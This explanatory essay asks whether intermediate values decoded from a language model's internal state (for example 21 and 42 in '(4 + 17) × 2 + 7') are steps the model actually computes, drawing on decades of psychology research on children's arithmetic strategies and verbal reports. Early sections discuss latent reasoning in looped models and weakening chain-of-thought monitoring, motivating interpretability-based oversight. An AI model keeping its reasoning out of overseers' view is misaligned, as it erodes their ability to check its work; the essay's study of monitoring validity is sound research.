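# Testing whether the intermediate steps decoded from a language model are the steps it computes

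## What it means to decode a hidden reasoning step

A large language model can answer some multi-step questions without writing down the steps. Given "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =", it may print only 49. In latent multi-step reasoning, the model reaches such an answer through intermediate results that it holds internally. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have built tools that turn a model's internal state into readable values. For this calculation, such a tool can display 21, then 42, then 49.

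The decoded output looks like a record of the model's working, and sometimes it probably is. But a tool can also recover 21 from a model that never added 4 to 17 as a separate step, or from one that did add them but reached 49 by another route. Telling these cases apart takes further tests, most of which closely resemble tests from psychology, where researchers faced a similar problem with people's descriptions of how they do mental arithmetic.

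### How a model answers without writing its working

Language models work on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. The model turns each token of its input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there:

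h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position as it enters layer ℓ, and u(ℓ) is that layer's update, which depends on that vector and the vectors at earlier positions. The running total is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next.

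A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one new token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again for the next one. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "17" can reflect the 4 before it but not the "× 2" after it, while the vector at "=" can reflect the whole expression. A model can therefore start work on a problem before it reaches the end of the question, and a statement about where it holds a value must specify both a layer and a token position.

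Reasoning models get past the limits of a single pass by writing intermediate results, which go back in as input for the next step. These written results are the model's chain of thought, which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. Without a chain of thought, any step the model takes before it starts to answer has to fit into its layers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a proof that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems whose computation grows with the size of the input. It also cites experiments in which models with too few layers failed certain multi-step tasks.

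A looped model stretches that limit by applying the same block of layers several times before it answers, without producing text between passes. Until recently, such models appeared mostly in research papers. At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique, also known as recurrent depth, in its Astra model. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, OpenAI loops only part of the architecture, and its researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the recurrence. Several of the safety researchers who spoke up were less worried about Astra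 than about other companies taking the method further.

Looping is one reason to care about hidden reasoning steps, and another is that models are getting better at reasoning without text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when staff prevented Astra from reasoning in text, it could still do far more than earlier models under the same restriction, including tasks that demand an immediate numeric answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which the card cites, suggest that the length of task a model can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. A few days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining was making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all", and that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading chains of thought. Both documents mention monitoring a network's internal activity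 as a possible supplement. Such monitoring needs a sound basis for inferring that the model took the steps the tool displays.

### Two running examples

Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered correctly with 49. Intermediate values are the results needed to reach the answer, in this case 21 and 42.

The other example is a question about the capital of the country where a named city is. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, three solved examples followed by the question, written as an unfinished sentence to complete. If the city is Lyon, the model needs two facts in sequence, that Lyon is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. A question that needs two facts in sequence is called a two-hop question, and France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is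 its bridge entity.

The decoded steps in the two examples could be wrong for different reasons. No model can memorise every possible sum, so one that does well on arithmetic problems it hasn't seen must be calculating something, though perhaps not in the order a textbook would. Facts about cities are finite, so a model might have stored a direct link between Lyon and Paris.

### Readable, computed, used

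A decoder is any tool that turns a model's internal state into a readable value. Some decoders are probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a chosen value from the state. Others are lenses, which use the model's own output vocabulary to turn the state into a ranked list of tokens. If a decoder returns 21, saying that the model "worked out 21 on the way" combines three separate claims. A value is readable if a decoder can recover it from the state, computed if the model formed it from the inputs, and used if the answer depends on it.

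Sometimes all three hold. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" in the lens output. They then performed an intervention, which means they changed part of the model's internal state during the run and observed the effect on the output. When they swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

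A probe can decode a value that the model never computed. Merin probed Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote the sum or difference of two digits. The test also included four random functions, each assigning an arbitrary output to every pair of digits. The probes read these outputs with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, as well as they read the real results. The model had never been shown the random functions, so it probably didn't compute them. More likely, its state identified the pair of digits, from which a trained probe can look up the output of any function.

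A model can also compute a value and then not use it. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a Spanish passage that never names its language, "Spanish" appeared in the lens output. They swapped it for "French", and the model still continued in fluent Spanish. The same swap did change the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question was to name a famous author in the passage's language. The model must keep track of the language in some form to continue the text, so only the word-like representation that the lens picks up went unused, and only when the model was continuing the passage.

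Whether a model uses a decoded value depends on the token position as well as the task. In the city question, Merin replaced the whole state at the city's last token with the state from a city in another country, and in 82 to 84 percent of prompts the answer became the other country's capital. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, a simple decoder recovered the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onwards, but the same replacement there had no effect through layer 20. Someone who decoded only at that token would have recovered the country from a place where the model was not using it.

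Finally, a model can use a value that a decoder fails to read. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model text with a fixed line width and had it continue the text. The model broke its lines at roughly the right column, which requires some measure of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens output at any position in the prompt. When they asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions. A blank readout is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a value.

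### Five explanations of a successful readout

Suppose a decoder returns the right intermediate value at the "=" sign for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and hundreds of similar arithmetic problems. At least five explanations fit that result.

1. The model computed 21 as a step and used it. It added 4 and 17, held the sum, and later layers doubled what they found there. Replace 21 with 30 inside such a model and it should answer 67.

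2. The model took a shortcut, a route from the question to the answer that skips the intermediate value, and 21 was a by-product. It could have worked out 4 × 2 + 17 × 2 + 7, which comes to 49 with no need for 21. For the city question a stored link from Lyon to Paris would do, with "France" active merely because both cities are associated with it. Pan and colleagues describe research that found neurons encoding such direct links, and another study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the shortcuts were gone. That second study also gives some comfort to people who use decoders: on questions prone to shortcuts, the models built no internal representation of the bridge entity, so finding one does count for something.

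3. The decoder read copies or mixtures of the inputs. Transformers carry traces of earlier tokens forward whether or not the problem needs them. Merin found that even an irrelevant number and a colour word left a trace at the last token of arithmetic prompts. A probe can profit from such traces without any addition having taken place. The sum of two digits can take 19 values, but once you know one of the digits only 10 remain, so a copy of a single digit already lifts a probe above chance. Layers also blend their inputs in ways that serve no particular calculation, and a generic blend of two numbers can make their difference as readable as their sum.

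4. The decoder did the inference itself. Suppose that the state stores the two numbers along separate directions, h = 4u + 17v, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length one. A linear probe multiplies the state by a set of weights w that it learned in training. If it has learned w = u + v, then w · h = 4 + 17 = 21. The addition happened in the probe. The model had only kept the two numbers. A decoder that is itself a language model brings a bigger version of the same problem, because it may supply from its own training the fact that Lyon is in France.

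5. The decoder recovered the value from an answer already formed. Take 7 from 49 and you have 42; halve that and you have 21. Paris likewise gives away France. Merin ran into this with Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, on word problems of the form a + b − c. A probe picked up a + b just before the last digit of the answer, but a + b is also the answer with c added back, and no choice of label for the probe can separate the two.

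More than one of these can be true of the same model at once. A model may compute 21 and use it while the residual stream still contains copies of 4 and 17, and a probe trained on that state will use whatever best predicts its target. High accuracy does little to distinguish these cases, since the random functions scored close to 1.00.

### Converging operations

Psychologists address this kind of difficulty with converging operations, a term Garner, Hake and Eriksen introduced in 1956 in *Operationism and the Concept of Perception*. These are two or more experimental procedures that together allow a researcher to select or eliminate the hypotheses that could explain a result. The procedures need different weaknesses, because if they could all succeed for the same wrong reason, running more of them wouldn't rule that reason out.

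A simple case comes from inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something in plain view while they attend to something else. In the experiments reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, an extra line appeared on a screen, and some people said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. They may not have seen the line, or they may have seen something and been reluctant to say so. The experimenters therefore asked them questions about the line and required an answer even if it felt like a guess. People who had taken in nothing should do no better than chance, but as a group, those who had denied noticing anything did better than that.

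That left open why participants had said no, so a further experiment included trials without a line to measure how often people answer "yes" when there is nothing to see. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and bias is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), where H is the rate of correct "yes" answers, F is the rate of false ones, and z converts a proportion into standard normal units. Across all participants, d′ was 1.81 and c was 0.31. A d′ of zero would mean that they could not tell the two kinds of trial apart, and a positive c means that they leaned towards "no". The denials alone could not have shown whether participants failed to see the line or were cautious about answering "yes". These group figures don't establish what any one person saw, but they make it hard to attribute every denial to a failure to see the line.

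Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommended the same strategy for research on infants, who cannot report what they see at all.

For the decoded 21, a second probe trained on the same states would add little, because both probes could compute 21 from copies of 4 and 17. Changing 21 to 30 mid-run and checking whether the model answers 67 is a different kind of test, which the random functions would be unlikely to pass. But if the edit also changed a copied 17 to 26, the model would answer 67 without ever having held 21 as a step. A control that keeps the copies fixed addresses this. The order in which values appear helps test the fifth explanation, because a decoder cannot work back to 21 from an answer the model has not yet formed.

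## How arithmetic researchers checked people's accounts of their strategies

A six-year-old who adds 3 and 6 may say that she started at 6 and counted "7, 8, 9". Nobody else observed those steps, so her account raises the same difficulty as a decoded 21. The psychologists who built the first detailed models of how children add avoided this difficulty by timing children's answers and inferring the steps from the times, rather than asking the children.

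### Counting up from the larger number

Groen and Parkman (1972) showed first graders addition problems no larger than 5 + 4 and had them press a button for the answer. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that the smaller of the two numbers best predicted response time. This is what you would expect if the children used the min strategy, which means starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller one. Adding 2 to 4 should take about as long as adding 2 to 7, because both take two counts. Solution time should rise linearly with the smaller number, because each extra unit adds one count. It rose by about 410 milliseconds per unit, a believable pace for a young child counting silently.

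Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, had set out the argument five years earlier. He imagined a mental counter with two operations, setting it to a number and moving it up by one. If setting the counter takes time α and each move takes time β, a problem that needs x counts takes

T = α + βx

Reading the problem and pressing the button also take time, and α absorbs that. The strategies differ only in x, which depends on where the child starts:

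| Starting point | Counts for 3 + 6 | Counts for 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 9 |
| The first number | 6 | 3 |
| The second number | 3 | 6 |
| The smaller number | 6 | 6 |
| The larger number (min strategy) | 3 | 3 |

Telling all five apart takes a full set of problems rather than a single one. Groen gave 37 first graders all 55 additions with answers up to 9, on five successive days, and analysed each child's average times over the last four. The min model fitted best for 20 of the children, and its fit was statistically significant. Counting from zero fitted one child's times better, and no model fitted the times of the other 16. For the 20 children together, each count took an estimated 0.34 seconds. These children were much faster than the model predicted on ties, problems with two equal numbers such as 4 + 4. When Groen treated those answers as memorised, the estimate rose to 0.41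 seconds, and the model explained 76 percent of the variance in average times, up from 57 percent.

Groen considered asking the children how they solved the problems but decided against it. He thought that an experimenter's small reactions can shape what a child says almost independently of what the child does, and that thinking aloud may change the child's procedure. With children this young, questions may also produce answers that are useless or totally misleading. Response times avoided these difficulties, provided that the time a problem takes depends on the number of steps.

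### What the slopes left open

Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but only by about 20 milliseconds per unit. Counting at that rate would mean getting through fifty numbers a second, which Groen and Parkman judged implausible. They proposed that adults retrieve the answer from memory, equally fast for every problem, and count only when retrieval fails, in roughly 5 percent of trials. If adults then count at a child's speed of 400 milliseconds per number, the average slope should be 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds. Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1989), in *A Componential Model for Mental Addition*, point out that this alone could account for the twentyfold difference between the age groups. On that reading, the 20-millisecond slope comes from averaging many retrievals, which have no slope, with a little slow counting, and is not the speed of any mental process.

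The children's slope was easier to interpret as counting, but it did not prove that they counted, because response times can only rule out models that predict different times. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, had tested the five models on 30 first graders with sums up to 5, and the min model fitted best there too. But they noted that a child who looked up answers in a mental table could produce identical times if the scan through the table took the right form. Widaman and colleagues make a similar point about a model in which people join two lengths along an internal number line.

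Suppes and Groen also noted that averaging the times over all the children, as they had done, made sense only if every child solved the problems in the same way. They expected a worse fit if that was wrong. Groen's dissertation dealt with part of the problem by analysing each child separately. But it still fitted one strategy at a time to each child, apart from the memorised answers, and a child might well use different strategies on different trials.

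### Siegler sorts the trials

Over the following years, the min model predicted solution times for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) wrote, "Despite all this support, the min model is wrong." He was summing up an experiment he had published the year before in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*. He had timed young children on simple additions, as earlier researchers had, but he had also collected their accounts of how they got their answers.

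The children described five approaches, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children described at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36 percent of trials. Yet the times, averaged over all trials, rose in a straight line with the smaller number, just as before. Without the children's accounts, Siegler would have drawn the usual conclusion that they used the min strategy.

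So the times suggested one strategy and the children described several. It wasn't obvious which to believe, given that the timing result had held up for fifteen years and that Groen had good reasons to distrust what young children say about their own thinking. Siegler settled it by dividing the times according to what the child had said on each trial. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86 percent of the variance in solution times. That was a closer fit than in the data as a whole, or in any of the past studies. On trials where they reported something else, it never explained as much as 40 percent, and it did poorly beside other predictors too. (The 86 percent measures how closely the times followed a line. It isn't the share of reports that were true.)

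### How a mixture passes for one strategy

The min model fitted the averages even though children used the min strategy on only about a third of trials. A made-up example shows how the model could fit even if nobody used the strategy. Suppose children solve four problems that all add up to 10, and they either remember the answer, which takes 2 seconds whatever the problem, or count from one, which always takes ten counts and 6 seconds. Suppose also that they count from one more often when the smaller number is larger.

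| Problem (illustrative) | Trials with counting from one | Trials with remembering | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 10% at 6 s | 90% at 2 s | 2.4 s |
| 8 + 2 | 20% at 6 s | 80% at 2 s | 2.8 s |
| 7 + 3 | 30% at 6 s | 70% at 2 s | 3.2 s |
| 6 + 4 | 40% at 6 s | 60% at 2 s | 3.6 s |

The averages rise by exactly 0.4 seconds for each unit in the smaller number. A researcher who saw only the last column would find a perfect min pattern and estimate a counting speed close to the one Groen and Parkman reported. The pattern disappears when the trials are sorted by strategy, because the children who count take 6 seconds on every problem and those who remember take 2. The averages rise only because counting becomes more common as the smaller number grows.

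The figures are invented, but children's mix of strategies does change in roughly this way. Siegler reports that kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy considerably more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they count from one more often. Counting from one takes ten counts on either problem, while the min strategy takes one count on 9 + 1 and five on 5 + 5. Each count is also slower and more error-prone for a young child who starts from an arbitrary number. When both numbers are small, children tend to retrieve the answer from memory. A good share of trials in Siegler's experiment did follow the min pattern, which presumably pushed the averages further in the same direction.

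### Why the sorted times support the reports

Siegler found that the min model fit some piles much better than others, so the children's accounts must have carried some information about how they solved the problems. If the accounts had been unrelated to the process, sorting by them would have been the same as sorting at random. Every pile would have contained about the same mixture of strategies, and the min model would have fit each about equally well.

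He also needed to check the trials where children reported other strategies. If children had counted up from the larger number on every trial but reported it on only some of them, the min trials would still have shown a close fit. The full test therefore starts with a report for each trial and a prediction of how each strategy should affect times or errors. The predicted pattern has to appear on trials where people reported that strategy and be weak or absent where they reported another.

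Children might also infer their strategy from how the trial went. A child who took a long time could say "I counted" because slow answers usually come from counting. That would fill the counting piles with slow trials, but it is much harder to see why it would make response times track the smaller number closely in the min pile and poorly in the others.

The test is weaker evidence about any single report. A group of trials can still show the timing pattern of its reported strategy when some of them are mislabelled, and in a later experiment by Siegler, some children audibly started counting at the larger number but then said they had counted from one. The sorted times support the claim that, taken together, most reports track the strategy well enough for its timing pattern to show.

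The reasoning can also be circular if researchers learn what counting looks like from trials on which people say they counted, then use that pattern to confirm that they did. The min model avoids this problem because Groen derived its prediction from the number of steps before anyone sorted trials by report. Researchers can also avoid it by telling people which strategy to use. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014) told 35 adults to solve additions by retrieval, by counting, or by decomposition, which means splitting a problem into easier parts (7 + 6 becomes 7 + 3 + 3). Counting and decomposition took about equally long overall, so average speed would not have distinguished them, but the effect of problem size did. Two-digit numbers slowed people more when they counted than when they decomposed, and more when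 they decomposed than when they retrieved. A demanding memory task, tracking the positions of flashing boxes at the same time, slowed counting most.

Assigning a strategy doesn't guarantee that people follow it. Hubber and colleagues asked participants to rate how often they had used the required strategy, so the study still relied partly on self-report. They also excluded one person who was far slower when supposedly using retrieval than when counting or using decomposition, trusting the response times over the person's account.

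### The same method with adults

Sorting trials by strategy can change conclusions about how fast people think as well as which strategies they use. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, compared 60 adults aged 18 to 31 with 60 aged 60 to 82, and recorded the strategy used on each of 40 single-digit problems. The younger adults were faster overall, but on trials where people retrieved the answer from memory, the two groups did not differ reliably in retrieval speed. The older adults seemed to be slower at reading the digits and speaking the answer. Averaging over all trials would have hidden this, particularly because the two groups used different mixes of strategies and the older group's mix was, if anything, more advanced.

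It is still unclear why adults take longer to add larger numbers. Barrouillet and Thevenot describe a study by LeFevre and colleagues in which adults reported retrieving the answer on more than 80 percent of small additions, but on only 47 percent of larger ones, excluding ties such as 6 + 6. Slower strategies on the larger problems would then explain most of the rise in times, but times also rose somewhat on the retrieval trials. Barrouillet and Thevenot then tested 91 adults adding numbers from 1 to 4, problems that nearly all researchers had assumed people solve from memory. Times increased steadily with the size of both numbers. Barrouillet and Thevenot take this as evidence for a compact, very fast procedure that runs along a number line or the sequence of number words.

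If they are right, sorting trials by self-report can misclassify some of them. People may not notice a procedure that takes a fraction of a second, and may say that they just knew the answer. Their trials would be counted as retrieval, and the only sign of the procedure would be that response times on those trials rise with problem size. But larger problems may also have weaker traces in memory, or suffer more interference from similar problems, and either would slow retrieval itself.

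### What wrong answers reveal

Errors can also show which strategy a child used. A child who doesn't remember 8 × 4 will often add 4 repeatedly, and Siegler describes two typical mistakes. She may lose track of how many fours she has added and answer 28 (seven fours) or 36 (nine fours). Or she may add the right number of fours but get one of the additions wrong and answer something like 33. A random guess wouldn't be especially likely to be 28 or 36.

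An answer of 28 to 8 × 4 doesn't show that a child was adding fours. Children make these same types of error most often when they retrieve answers from memory, and so do adults under time pressure. Siegler's explanation is that people associate a problem with whatever answers they have given to it, right or wrong. In his computer simulation of addition, each problem has links of varying strength to several possible answers, and the chance of retrieving an answer is its link's share of the total strength. If the link from 2 + 1 to 3 has a strength of 0.8 out of a total of 1, the simulation retrieves 3 on 80 percent of attempts. By the same mechanism, a child who once added seven fours instead of eight would strengthen the link between 8 × 4 and 28. Months later, the child could retrieve 28 without adding anything.

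The error is then some evidence of how the child learned the problem, but only weak evidence of what she did this time. Consistent with this account, third and fourth graders are likely to retrieve the correct answer to the same problems they are likely to get right by repeated addition. Response times should help to distinguish retrieval from addition, since adding up a string of fours takes longer than remembering a number. A quick answer of 28 is more likely to come from memory.

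Errors are also scarce when the problems are easy. In Groen's experiment, 27 of the 37 children made fewer than ten mistakes in 220 trials, and Suppes and Groen had too few errors to analyse. Groen's more basic objection was that errors are of limited use for working out a procedure that succeeds. For simple addition, researchers had to rely mainly on response times. Multiplication gives children more opportunities to make mistakes.

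### Multiplication and subtraction

Reed, Stevenson and colleagues (2015), in *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, used times, accuracy, errors and strategy choice together to test children's reports of their strategies. The Dutch team had 106 third graders in mainstream primary schools solve simple multiplication problems and say afterwards how they had done it. Earlier research had established what to expect of each strategy. For instance, children who say they remembered an answer should usually have been quick, and children should report remembering more often on problems they find easy. The team tested how well the reports predicted performance in line with such patterns.

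Two other factors could have made the children's reports look more accurate than they were. Children who are good at mathematics may answer quickly and also be more inclined to say "I just knew it", even when they calculated. Easy problems may also lead to both fast answers and claims of remembering. The analyses therefore accounted for features of the problems and for each child's mathematical ability, verbal ability and phonological decoding speed (roughly, how fast a child turns written words into sounds). Verbal ability was relevant because a fluent child may give a better description of the same procedure.

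The reports were largely consistent with the known patterns, and the team concluded that they are a valid way to assess how children multiply. This adds to Siegler's result because the Dutch reports had to agree with several kinds of evidence, while his min test relied on one strategy's unusually precise prediction about time. A child who guessed her strategy from how long she took to answer might match the timing pattern, but her reports would not match the pattern of errors.

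In both experiments, the researchers checked reports only from children they had asked to describe their strategies. The times and errors can confirm that the children used the strategies they described, but not whether they would have used them if nobody had asked. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found in *The validity of verbal protocols* that thinking aloud altered accuracy even in simple addition, so asking for reports may have changed the children's strategies too.

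In *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction*, Robinson (2001) had students in Grades 1, 3 and 5 solve simple subtraction problems under one of three conditions. Some gave no report, some described their method after solving the problem, and some described it while they worked. One of her aims was to test for reactivity, a change in a process caused by measuring it. The times and errors of the students who gave no report serve as the baseline. If the reporting groups are slower or make different mistakes, asking for a report has probably changed how they subtract.

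Two reporting groups are useful because the methods have different weaknesses. Children who describe their work as they subtract rely less on memory, but describing it takes some of their attention from the subtraction. Describing it afterwards doesn't interfere with the subtraction, at least on the first problem, but children may have forgotten part of what they did. Robinson's students also varied a good deal in speed, accuracy and strategy, so a single average over all of them would have been open to the same objection as the averages for addition.

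## When people's accounts and their behaviour disagree

The doubts about children's reports were part of a wider dispute over whether people can observe their own thinking at all. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have poor access to the processes behind their own answers and choices. One problem they raised, which Russo and colleagues single out, is that people report mental events that never happened. Someone who doesn't know how she reached an answer can still work out how a person would probably reach it, and may sincerely report that as a memory.

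K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon responded in 1980 with a theory of when reports are sound. It centres on short-term memory, the small amount of material a person is holding in mind. People can report this material without disturbing the task if it is already in words. This claim does not cover pictures, which people must first put into words, or practised processes that run automatically and leave little trace in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon advised experimenters to ask people what they are thinking but never to ask them to explain it, because explanations invite theorising. They also warned that people reporting afterwards may forget or invent things, and they expected even thinking aloud to disrupt tasks that already fill short-term memory.

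Mental arithmetic meets these conditions only some of the time. A child who counts "7, 8, 9" under her breath is holding words in mind and should be able to report them. An adult who sees 3 + 4 and immediately says 7 may have nothing in mind to report except the 7.

### Reports that change the process

Russo and colleagues distinguish reactivity from false reporting, which means misdescribing the process that took place. In a case of reactivity, a person may accurately describe a calculation that she would not have done if nobody had asked.

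To test for reactivity, they gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Each student solved one kind in silence and another while thinking aloud, and reported afterwards on the remaining two. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on hard addition problems, in which students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column. It raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two gambles, and made no reliable difference to accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles.

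The loss of accuracy in addition fits Ericsson and Simon's warning about heavy memory loads, but the other results do not fit their theory well. It implies that thinking aloud should not affect the gambles but might affect the pattern puzzles, which required people to turn pictures into words. Yet the puzzles were the only task on which thinking aloud had no reliable effect on accuracy or speed. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers could not yet use theory to predict when reports are harmless, and should check by including a silent group. Even this check can miss a change in the process if speed and accuracy stay the same.

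Asking afterwards doesn't remove the problem. In the same experiment, performance also changed on some tasks when students worked in silence but knew they would have to report afterwards. They may have memorised a few steps to report. The effect can also carry over to later problems. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* describes a study of ninety-nine 14-year-olds who answered six questions twice, a week apart. Fifty-eight wrote down their answers and explanations, and 41 described their thinking aloud, both during and after each problem. The two groups used different mixes of strategies in the first session, and their choices changed differently by the second. The study had no group that solved the problems without explaining, so it compares only two ways of asking.

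LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) concluded that adults take longer over larger sums mainly because they calculate more of the answers instead of remembering them. After each problem, the researchers asked participants to describe what they had done and assign it to a category such as remembering or counting. This conclusion depends a good deal on reactivity, which occurs when asking people to report their strategies changes which ones they use. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) repeated the method with biased instructions, and *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) cites their result as evidence of reactivity.

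Biased instructions can have two effects that look identical in the reports. Suppose an experimenter hints that most people calculate, and reports of calculation go up. People may be calculating more, or they may only be saying so. More calculation should make answers slower, particularly on the larger problems, while a mere change of label should leave the times alone. If the solving itself changes, LeFevre's explanation becomes harder to assess, because asking about strategies may have produced some of the calculation that participants then reported. (Researchers who alter a language model's internal state face a similar risk.)

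### Forgotten steps and invented ones

Russo and colleagues also compared the content of the reports. Some students who reported afterwards had only their answer in front of them, and others had the original problem. For the addition task, the average numbers of statements per problem were:

| Statements | While thinking aloud | Afterwards, with the answer | Afterwards, with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
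| Early steps | 3.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Late steps | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| All statements | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 |

Students left out more than 80 percent of the early steps when they had only the answer to go on. When they could see the problem, they listed more early steps than students who had talked while they worked. Some of the extra steps may have been real ones that the others didn't mention, and there is no perfect record of the process to check against. But column addition is a fixed routine, so anyone who can see the numbers can work out which sums must have come up. Russo and colleagues suspected that the students were reconstructing steps, and advised against showing people the problem when asking for a report.

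A decoder that can read 4 and 17 has the same opportunity to reconstruct 21.

An invented step is easy to spot when part of the process can be observed. Siegler and Eric Jenkins studied 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. The children solved seven addition problems a day for about thirty sessions and explained after each problem how they had done it, while a video camera recorded them. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy. Some realised that they were doing something new and more efficient. Others noticed no change, and some of these said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

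In those cases the recording is better evidence than the child's report. A child who works out 3 + 6 by saying "6, 7, 8, 9" has not counted from one on that trial, even if she says afterwards that she did. Her mistake is understandable, because counting from one was a familiar method and would have given the same answer. Siegler does not explain why the children said they had counted from one, but habit seems a likely reason. Jenkins and Siegler wanted to find the exact trial on which each child first used the new strategy, and relying on the reports alone would have dated some of those discoveries too late.

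### Steps too fast to notice

Uittenhove and colleagues looked for counting that people do without noticing. They had 90 students at the University of Geneva solve all 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A voice-operated switch timed the answers, and the researchers corrected the times for how readily the switch responded to each spoken number. Because of Kirk and Ashcraft's result, they did not ask about strategies during these trials. A week later the students solved every problem once more and, after each one, said how they had solved it.

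People reported remembering the answer 85 percent of the time, both for additions with a sum of 3 and for those with a sum of 10. Yet they took an average of 756 milliseconds when the sum was 3 and 960 when it was 10. That difference could not be explained by people reporting calculation more often for the larger sum.

The main analysis concerned 51 students who almost always reported remembering the answers to small additions, those with sums up to 10. All of them had reported it for every addition of two different numbers from 1 to 4. The researchers kept only the problems that each student claimed to have remembered, and measured how much the time rose for each unit added to the sum:

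| Type of small addition | Example | Rise per unit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers from 1 to 4 | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Ties | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| 1 and a number from 5 to 9 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| The rest | 2 + 6 | −5 ms (not reliably different from zero) |

The strongest effect of size was on the smallest problems, which children learn first and practise most, and for which you would expect memory to be most reliable. If m and n are the two numbers, the times followed roughly

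T = α + β(m + n), with β ≈ 45 milliseconds

On average, answer times rose about as much when the first number grew as when the second did. Answers took 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1 and 918 for 4 + 3, or about 50 milliseconds more for each of the four extra units. The rise was steeper for people with less working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time. Each extra unit added 70 milliseconds for the third of the group with the lowest working memory scores and 29 for the third with the highest. On the other types of problem, working memory did not reliably affect the slope.

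Uittenhove and colleagues propose that adults count these small sums automatically. To add 3 and 2, a person mentally represents the first number as three separate items and counts through them from 1 to 3, then does the same for the second number, reaching 5. Each step takes about 45 milliseconds, close to the 40 or so that people need per item when they check whether a digit was in a short list they have just seen. The person is aware only of the final number. On their account, the procedure stops working above 4 because people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention at once. For larger numbers, people mostly turn to memory.

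The students were not necessarily careless when they said they remembered. The experimenters had defined remembering as recalling "the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind", and an answer that a student reached by counting without noticing would also fit that definition.

### Two explanations for the same times

Jamie Campbell and Yalin Chen rejected the counting explanation. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) set out their main objections and replied to them in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*

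Chen and Campbell argued that memory alone could produce the rising times. In Campbell's network interference model, a problem such as 3 + 4 also activates related facts in memory, which compete with the right answer. The competition becomes stronger as the numbers grow, so larger sums take longer to retrieve even without counting. Thevenot and Barrouillet replied that interference should slow the other small additions too. The times for those additions showed no such rise, even with sums of 10 left out.

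That reply assumes that the effect of size really does stop at 4. According to Chen and Campbell, times go on rising up to a sum of 8 and only then fall, because people know sums of 10 especially well and sums of 9 benefit from being close to them. Thevenot and Barrouillet saw no mechanism by which being close would help, and pointed out that sums of 11 ought to benefit as well. In the original data, sums of 11 took about 0.3 seconds longer than sums of 10. (The rejoinder gives the gap as almost three seconds, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

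The conclusion depends heavily on which problems are included. The last row of the table covers 18 additions, and 12 of them have a sum of 9 or 10. If those 12 are included, the flat slope may reflect something special about sums near 10, but excluding them leaves only six additions to test whether the rise stops.

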